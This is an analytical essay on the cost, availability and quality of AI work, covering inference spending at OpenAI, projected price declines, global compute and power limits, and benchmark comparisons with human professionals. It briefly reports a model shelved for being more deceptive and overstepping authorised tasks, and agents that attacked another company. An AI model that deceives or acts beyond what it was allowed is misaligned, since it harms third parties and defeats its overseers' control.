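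A fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long, because twelve more doublings would take the median researcher's use to nearly $10 million a day.

At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for speedrun contributors, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, half the agents' $2,400. But OpenAI's staff probably cost far more than that. Someone who costs the company $1 million a year costs $4,000 for each of 250 working days, so the agents would cost 60% as much as the person. In either case, inference at list prices has become comparable in cost to salaries. OpenAI's own cost of running the models may be lower, although it could otherwise have used the chips to serve paying customers.

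The agents may be doing a lot of work, so heavy spending doesn't show that an hour of AI work is expensive. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by that time gives about $53 per hour of running time, though this is rough because the $2,400 is a median and the running time is an average. Work that would take a person an hour then costs about $5 if an agent is ten times as fast as a person, and about $530 if it is a tenth as fast. The published figures don't show which is closer, and The Rundown AI points out that running time is a poor guide to the quality of the output.

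In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If that is the agents' true value, they are worth their list price when a researcher costs at least $6,000 a day, since 40% of $6,000 is $2,400. A researcher at that rate costs $1.5 million a year, which is high but not absurd for a leading AI company. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence.

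The agents' bill also excludes supervision. OpenAI found that researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The total cost of those tasks is unknown, and the researchers' time could account for more of it than the $2,400 a day spent on tokens.

### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Newman assumes that an AI can already do the work and projects how fast its price will fall. Chips were delivering about 1.27 times as much computing per dollar each year, and AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency every nine months, which is a factor of 2.52 a year. Together, these trends would cut the price by a factor of 3.2 a year. That is a factor of about ten over two years and about 1,000 over six, enough to take an AI from $1,000 an hour to $1.

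The cost of computing falls by about 21% a year on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, not by 27% as Newman writes. They found that Nvidia's H100 chip offered about 2.1 times as much computing per dollar as its predecessor from roughly three years earlier, a gain of about 27% a year. Getting 27% more for the same money cuts the cost of a fixed amount of computing to 1/1.27, or 79%, of what it was. The error hardly affects the projection, because a true 27% fall would bring the $1 AI forward by only about four months.

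Chips contribute little to the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote a longer-term estimate that puts hardware progress nearer to 20% a year, excluding an unusually fast period before 2008. Using that estimate would delay the $1 AI by about four months. But if algorithms took 18 months to double in efficiency instead of nine, the $1 AI would take almost ten years instead of six. With no algorithmic progress at all, it would take 29 years.

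The nine-month figure was the weakest part of the projection in 2023. It came from research on training image-recognition programs, and Newman applied it to the cost of running an AI that didn't yet exist. He acknowledged that neither trend was guaranteed to continue, and that the first AGI might cost more than $1,000 an hour.

So far, prices have fallen at least as fast as Newman projected. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Newman's rate implies about a ninefold fall over the same 23 months. The size of the fall varied a lot between tasks. Epoch AI also found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading systems within about a year.

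These declines are in price, which can fall for reasons unrelated to technology. A company can cut its profit margin to win customers, for example, but it can't keep doing so forever. Models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up the model) provide a better test of technological progress, because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them and competition keeps the price near the cost of running them.

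Price per token also differs from price per task. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model uses ten times as many tokens to reason through each task, the customer pays the same per task. This is a particular problem with agents, whose long runs consume tokens at every step.

Average token prices are harder still to interpret. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. That is much faster than Newman's trend, but the index doesn't track the price of a fixed ability, so it can fall simply because customers switch to weaker, cheaper models. Cheaper tokens also didn't prevent large bills. After encouraging its staff to use as many tokens as they could, Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and had to limit each person's spending.

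In Newman's projection, most of the decline has to come from algorithms, but his nine-month figure measured gains in training, not inference. The two are connected because a developer that gets the same ability from a smaller model saves money on training and on every use of the model. But some improvements help only one of them. For example, serving more customers at once on each chip makes inference cheaper but not training.

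"Algorithmic progress" also covers several kinds of improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning method have contributed perhaps a tenfold gain in total since 2018, excluding the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. A doubling every nine months would have produced a gain of several hundredfold or more over that period. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the gain came from other sources, such as better training data or the Transformer itself. The tenfold figure is weak evidence, because it is the quick impression of a writer who disclaims any expertise in the subject. But it suggests that anyone extrapolating the trend should ask which kinds of improvement are still available.

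The rate at which prices fall determines how much the dispute over the cost of the newest abilities matters for a forecast. If prices fall 3.2-fold a year, an ability that first appears at $350 an hour, Ord's highest figure, takes about 11 months to reach the engineer's $120 and a little over two years to reach $25. On the LessWrong author's figures, it is cheaper than the engineer from the start. A forecaster who doesn't know whose cost figures are right is therefore uncertain by about a year about when the ability becomes cheaper than the engineer.

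The trend in hourly cost matters more. If the hourly cost of the newest ability tripled every year, it would rise almost as fast as the price of each existing ability fell. Each new generation of agents would then take about 11 months longer to become as cheap as a person than the generation released a year earlier. After five years, the wait would be more than five years, and the time-horizon trend would be nearly useless for predicting when AI could affordably do a job. The flat trend is therefore the reply's most important finding, and it would be worth checking again on the models of late 2026, with failures and experiments included.

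### The $25 threshold and the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were much less optimistic about cost than Newman. As one step in their forecast, they put the chance of running a human-equivalent AI for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at 16%. No such AI existed at the time, so they had no price to track. Instead, they estimated how much computing an AI would need to match a human brain and what that computing would cost.

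The hourly cost of a brain's worth of computing is the number of chips required multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose it rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at full capacity, and that the computing a dollar buys grows 27% a year, or 119-fold over 20 years.

| Operations per second needed | Cost per hour at the start | Cost per hour 20 years later |
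|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | $0.02 |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $2.10 |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | $21 |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | $210 |
| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $21,000 |

The table uses round numbers to show how the anchor works, and they aren't Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own. With these inputs, an AI that needs up to about 10¹⁸ operations a second costs less than $25 an hour by the 2040s. Someone who accepted them and still gave a 16% chance of meeting the threshold would have to believe that the AI will very probably need more operations a second, or that chips will improve more slowly.

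Expert estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. If so, a single H100 would be enough, and the hardware was already cheap enough in 2023. The brain anchor can therefore justify almost any probability, depending on which estimate one accepts and how inefficient one expects the software to be.

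Models in use today offer a rough check. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov guesses that the largest models of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each have 10 to 20 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). Generating a token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses, and large models typically use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If a model with 20 trillion parameters uses a twentieth of them and generates 100 tokens a second, it performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it used all of them, it would perform about 4 × 10¹⁵.

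Those two figures lie on either side of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and far below 10¹⁸. The estimate is crude because it starts from a guess about model size and ignores the computing a model needs to read long documents. Chips also rarely run at full capacity. But even a tenfold error would leave a large gap below 10¹⁸. Models that can do hours of skilled software work seem to need hundreds of times less computing than the table's maximum for a $25 AI.

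This doesn't refute the 16%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the cost of an AI that could do nearly all valuable work, and today's models can't. The remaining abilities might need much more computing. But some of the work AI already does can now be priced directly, which is better evidence than any estimate based on the brain. Inference for software tasks costs $3.60 an hour, or 3% of a $120 hourly wage, which is well below their threshold. In the earlier example, failures and checking raised the cost of the same kind of work to $37.20 an hour, which is above it.

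## Availability: how many copies can run, and who may use them

An hour of AI work can cost $3.60 and still be unavailable because every suitable chip is already in use. Newman's *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* therefore separates availability from cost. It defines cost as the resources a copy uses as it runs, mainly chip time and electricity, and excludes price because a shortage can raise it.

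In early 2026, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%. Epoch AI considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's rush for computing power the most likely cause (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Running a copy took no more chip time or electricity than before, so anyone watching only the price might have wrongly concluded that AI had become less efficient.

### Counting the copies

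The number of copies comes from a short formula:

copies = (number of chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per copy

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the figures needed to estimate how many copies of a model could run at once. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the newer GB300s, together roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. A rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, can generate about 400,000 tokens a second, or 5,600 per chip. At that rate, all 3.4 million chips would generate 19 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI's total is 20 billion because GB300s are faster. It assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, and 20 billion divided by 35 is about 570 million copies.

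But that is for short requests, with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. A coding agent reads far more, including files, error messages and its own earlier steps. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips generate only 500 million tokens a second, enough for 14 million copies.

Long inputs use so much of a rack's capacity because the rack must store and process each user's input separately. To generate a token, the rack moves Kimi's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to its processors. It can do this once for everyone it is serving, so extra users add little work at first. But each user also needs a separate store of processed input (the KV cache), which the rack rereads for every new token, and processing a long input in the first place takes a lot of computing. In Epoch AI's idealised model, adding users stops raising a rack's output at about 870 users for short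 requests, but at about 130 when inputs reach 25,000 tokens.

The table shows how many copies, in millions, the same 3.4 million chips could run under different assumptions.

| | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips run copies at 35 tokens a second | 570 | 170 | 14 |
| Each copy needs ten times as many tokens | 57 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Only 20% of chips run copies | 110 | 34 | 2.9 |
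| Both changes | 11 | 3.4 | 0.29 |

The second row assumes that an agent needs ten times as many tokens for a task but must finish it in the same time, so it has to generate 350 tokens a second. If it generated only 35, the number of copies wouldn't change, but each would do a tenth as much work. The 20% in the third row comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which uses it as a cautious figure for the share of computing power that serves paying customers. Training could take up most of the rest.

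The answers differ by a factor of 2,000 for the same number of chips, so published estimates that look far apart may differ only in their assumptions. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put the world total at 6.8 million AI workers, assuming that each generates 100 tokens a second and that half of all capacity is idle to allow for peaks in demand. Applying those assumptions to Epoch AI's figures gives 2.5 million copies for the longest inputs and 30 million for the middle length, so the two sources roughly agree.

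Li and Bye estimated how many agents could run on chips equipped with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They multiplied the number of chips this memory could equip by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

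A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, whereas a full-time employee works about 40. The 33 million to 171 million agents could therefore work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees, but they might not be able to replace that many people. When Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could run about seven million digital workers, it warned against expecting seven million job losses, because AI still couldn't do many of the tasks people do.

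Epoch AI expects the number of tokens the world can generate, for a fixed model and input length, to grow 3.4-fold a year. Capacity for agents may be growing faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports a 4.6-fold rise for agent work, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, though this estimate uses rough proxies such as Google's token traffic. If both the 3.4-fold and tenfold trends continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year. Since usage can't exceed supply, prices would rise and many users would move to smaller models.

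### Chips, memory, power and land

Running more copies requires more efficient models or more hardware. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of that total was running, because chips take a quarter or two to go from sale to use.

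Larger orders of chips take longer to fill. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that a cloud company could get 1,000 chips within weeks or months, while 100,000 would take months to years. Ten million would take three to five years because the manufacturer, TSMC, would have to build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits. Each costs about $200 million, and ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced kind, expected to ship 55 in 2022. Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, also limits supply. According to VoxBooster, a compilation of industry statistics, TSMC is on course for a packaging capacity of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which is still too few to meet its orders.

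Li and Bye base their estimate on memory because they think it limits chip production more than anything else. VoxBooster lists high-bandwidth memory as sold out for all of 2026. Agents add to the demand for memory. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) likewise finds that agents reuse more than 95% of their context from the cache. Caching saves a great deal of computing, but the text has to stay in memory between steps.

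The chips also need electricity. Those covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average use, not counting servers and cooling. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and the company expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. Twelve gigawatts, for example, would be about 40% of what California generates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put construction times at about two years for solar and wind, four for plants that burn fuel and ten for nuclear. New fuel-burning plants would therefore be finished in time for OpenAI's expansion only if construction has already started. Solar and wind farms could be ready in time, but data centres also need power at night and on calm days.

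Finally, a data centre needs a site, and many communities no longer want one. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict construction, across 10 states, in the US elections of 3 November. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), and opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The number of measures doesn't show how much computing power they will block. Developers can build in another county or country, but they then have to find land and a grid connection again.

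### How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 46%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of building enough chips and power plants for transformative AGI by 2043 at 46%, assuming that the earlier steps in their forecast had succeeded.

In one forecast, AI does about 10% of the world's paid work, or a trillion hours a year. Each copy would need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. With chips 100 times as powerful as an H100, and about 50 chips per wafer (the silicon disc on which factories make chips), running the copies would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers. The estimate for training is even less certain, at 20,000 to a billion wafers. Because the total is so uncertain, the forecast uses five possible values from 100,000 to a billion wafers, plus a case at either end. It treats all seven cases as equally likely and assigns each a guessed chance of success.

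| Wafers needed | Gigawatt-sized power plants needed | Chance of enough wafers | Chance of enough power | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

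The last column, which pairs wafers with power, averages 46%. Multiplying the wafer column's average (51%) by the power column's (57%) would have given only 29%. The pairing is reasonable, since an AI that needs few chips also needs little electricity.

Chip production has since grown much faster than the smaller cases require. The one-million-wafer case requires 200,000 wafers a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Nvidia was using about 20,000 a year in early 2023, so reaching 200,000 in 15 years would take 17% annual growth. In 2025, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled to 20 million H100 equivalents, an increase of about 13 million. At 50 H100s per wafer, that is around 270,000 wafers. That figure covers every manufacturer, not only Nvidia, and is probably too high because newer chips get more computing power out of each wafer. Even so, the industry seems to have achieved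 most of the 15-year growth in about three years. This was possible because, by their estimate, Nvidia was using only about 0.5% of the most advanced wafers, while many of the others went into phones and laptops.

This barely changes the 46%, though, since making the one-million-wafer case certain would add only two points. The average is low mainly because three of the seven cases have almost no chance, which caps it at about 58% even if the other four were certain. The equal weights therefore matter more than the guesses about factories. If each of the four smaller cases were twice as likely as each of the three larger ones, the same guesses would give 58%.

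There is some reason to favour the smaller cases. Li and Bye's 33 million to 171 million agents, running nonstop, would run for 0.3 to 1.5 trillion hours a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target for 2043 was one trillion, so the chips shipped by 2027 might already supply enough hours of AI work to meet it. But companies will use many of those chips for training, today's agents can't do most jobs, and an hour of running time may not equal an hour of human work.

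### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

There are far fewer figures for how many copies companies run than estimates of how many they could run. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June, counting a workday as eight hours.

Since 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours, OpenAI was running about one copy per researcher around the clock, or three during office hours. *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder milestone requires 30 copies per research engineer, each much faster and more skilled than OpenAI's.

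Running time is a poor measure of output. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that failed attempts, dead ends and time spent watching other jobs all count towards the total. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours and checks it every ten minutes adds a full workday, although a person could make the same checks in perhaps an hour between other tasks. If agents did the same work twice as fast, OpenAI would report half as many agent-workdays, even though output had not changed.

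OpenAI also has more direct evidence of output. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. Fewer people asked for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding drop-in sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. These signs suggest that the agents were doing useful work, but less than the work of three researchers for every human.

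### Models that exist but few people can use

A developer with plenty of spare chips can still restrict who uses a model. In April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so even paying customers didn't always get an answer from Fable 5.

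OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers had to wait until mid-November for GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster would count GPT-6.1 Astra only when dating an ability from its first appearance in a laboratory rather than from its public release.

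Restrictions can apply inside a company too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI also confined Astra to more secure research systems because of early evidence about the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore barely change the total amount of AI computing.

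Companies also ration released models. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers in 2026 that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic had already introduced weekly limits, blaming a small fraction of users who ran Claude around the clock. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding agent each week reached four million. GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. A subscription can therefore cost the same but buy less work, which is another reason not to measure scarcity by price.

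Large buyers can get chips more easily in a shortage. SuperDataScience describes H100 rental as unreliable for teams that haven't reserved chips in advance. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one xAI data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power still used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they can keep growing for a while by taking chips that would otherwise go to others. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and could then grow little faster than the supply of chips.

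## Quality: how AI work compares with human experts

The value of ten million copies of an AI depends on how good their work is. To measure that, a tester has to choose people to compare the AI with, tasks to set and someone to judge the work, and each choice can change the result. An AI may draft contracts better than a trainee but worse than a partner. It may do well on a standard lease and badly on a merger agreement, and a client may be happy with a draft that another lawyer would send back.

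### Percentile scales

An AI's level on Morris and colleagues' percentile scale depends on who counts as a skilled adult. A translator at the 90th percentile of everyone who speaks two languages might be below average among court interpreters.

Percentiles are also expensive to measure, especially near the top. To place an AI at the 99th percentile on a task, a tester needs at least 100 skilled people to do that task, and even 100 is too few. An AI truly at the 97th percentile would beat at least 99 of 100 randomly chosen people about one time in five.

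Each of the 220 main tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from office work, takes an average of $361 worth of a professional's time. Paying 100 people to do every task would cost nearly $8 million, not including grading. GDPval instead uses one professional per task.

### Blind comparisons of finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan.

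For the main 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's product with the task writer's without being told which was which. Graders could sometimes tell anyway, as when xAI's Grok referred to itself by name. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader thought the AI's product was at least as good.

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on GDPval, at 47.6%. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a score that Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

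These scores count ties as wins for the AI, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If they tied on a fifth of tasks and each won half of the rest, the AI would score 60%. The public leaderboard also reports wins alone, and Epoch AI uses that figure for its default chart.

An AI's chance of beating a randomly chosen professional at a task is its percentile among those professionals, so its win rate over many tasks is its average percentile. But an average of 85 could come from an AI at the 85th percentile on every task, or from one that beats everyone on 85% of tasks and no one on the rest. Also, GDPval accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, so its professionals weren't chosen at random.

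GDPval also provides figures for the cost of checking and redoing AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of trying a model first as

cost = running the model + expert review + (1 − win rate) × cost of doing the task by hand

Reviewing the model's work cost $86 on average, and running GPT-5 cost less than $1. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, trying the model first saves about 15% of the $361 cost of having an expert do the task. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, which would save about 61% if the other costs stayed the same and the expert accepted ties. A perfect model would save at most 76%, because someone would still have to review its work.

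### Paid projects and problems with known answers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's, which is also GDPval's standard. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the best agent in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

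Other tests use problems with a correct answer instead of comparing products. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each clearly defined and typically taking a world expert about a day or less. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were marked wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

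Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time.

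The emergency cases are the fairer comparison, because a hospital would normally involve specialists in the very hard ones. MAI-DxO still leads by 33 percentage points on the emergency cases. It did slightly worse on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, while the physicians did better, so a case that is difficult for a doctor isn't necessarily difficult for an AI.

### Why one model gets such different scores

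The tests below all involve GPT-6 Astra. Apart from the physics and freelance results, the scores come from the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What Astra had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Solve a clearly defined physics calculation | 98% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve a research-level mathematics problem | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out a task on a computer, with credit for partial success | 72.6% |
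| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Write a code change that a project's maintainers would accept | 53.3% |
| AutomationBench | Complete a workflow across several business applications | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Match a professional on a paid freelance project | About 21% |

The highest scores are on problems that come with all the necessary information and have one right answer.

GDPval's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to people, using a company's private software, handling personal data or having a lot of unwritten knowledge. The main 220 tasks cover only 14% of the relevant job tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do the rest of those jobs.

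GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is needed, whereas GDPval asks for the brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at filling routine gaps and at asking questions when the answer matters, so this weakness may have shrunk.

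But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because MAI-DxO had to ask for what it needed and still did well. Its cases did have a correct diagnosis, whereas in many workplaces goals change during a project and people disagree about whether the result is good (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Scores also depend on how a test treats errors. In GDPval, an AI's work can contain a mistake and still be judged better than the professional's. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two stricter tests. A version of AutomationBench gives no credit if the agent breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, and a legal test gives none if a document contains a serious fabrication. Strict scoring lowers scores especially on long projects. If an AI gets each part of a project right 98% of the time, and errors are independent,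 it will complete a 40-part project without a mistake only 45% of the time.

Which approach is better depends on how the work will be used. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the experts preferred GPT-5's version. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, only around 18% of all its work was unfit for use, much better than its 39% win rate suggests.

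But about 3% of the losing products, or roughly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. At that rate, catastrophes that cost an average of $10,000 would cancel savings of $200 per product.

Tests of similar work can even disagree about which model is better. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has models do GDPval's tasks and then uses AI judges to compare their products with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the two are nearly level, although Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. (The ratings don't show how far either model is ahead of human professionals, because the scale is fixed to another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.)

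### Chess and the speed of recent progress

Newman's chess precedent, a 30-year climb from passable amateur to world champion, is easy to put into numbers because chess has an unusually good measure of quality, the Elo rating. If player A is rated *a* and player B is rated *b*, then A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A club player might be rated 1,500 and a world champion 2,800, a gap of 1,300 points. The club player can expect to win about one game in 1,800 against the champion. Closing the gap in 30 years means gaining about 43 points a year.

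AI has gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on some recent benchmarks in months. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI in unfamiliar environments, according to R&D World. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored highest at 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 99.9% with its adapter and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed.

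Elo ratings run from beginners to champions, while most benchmarks cover a much narrower range, so this doesn't mean that AI made 30 years of chess-like progress in seven months. In a chess benchmark where a program played only opponents rated 2,000, it would score 24% when rated 1,800 and 76% when rated 2,200. At 43 points a year, that 400-point gain would take about nine years, and the score would change much more slowly before and after.

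A series of tests gives a better comparison. Lee recalls that in 2020 the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to computer science, where guessing scores 25%. Six years later Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest research-level problems. The subjects aren't identical, but progress was much faster than in chess, and over a wider field. At least for mathematics, the chess precedent now looks far too slow. For freelance work, there is only about a year of results, too little to say how long AI will take to manage the remaining 59% of projects.

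### Scores rank models but don't measure the gaps

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Similarly, a pupil who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better. Telling whether progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming.

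On tests of paid work, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than 16-fold in just over a year. The best score on GDPval less than doubled, from 47.6% to 84.9%, in a shorter period. Neither ratio measures how much AI improved. The value of an extra point also depends on the job. Lewis's examples are an autopilot, for which almost any error rate may be too high, and scientific discovery, where even occasional success could be transformative.

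Combining benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on about 50 of them and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models and σ is an S-shaped curve. If α is 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level and 88% puts it two units above. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%, but only because of the curve's shape. Lewis points out that a different curve fits the data about equally well.

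This affects the dispute over whether AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Lewis suggests that the tests may have changed instead. Many new benchmarks for mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and he estimates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, so steady progress could look like acceleration. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI also cautions that its three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately targeted. Newer models are undisputedly better, but the evidence that progress has sped up across all kinds of work is therefore weak.

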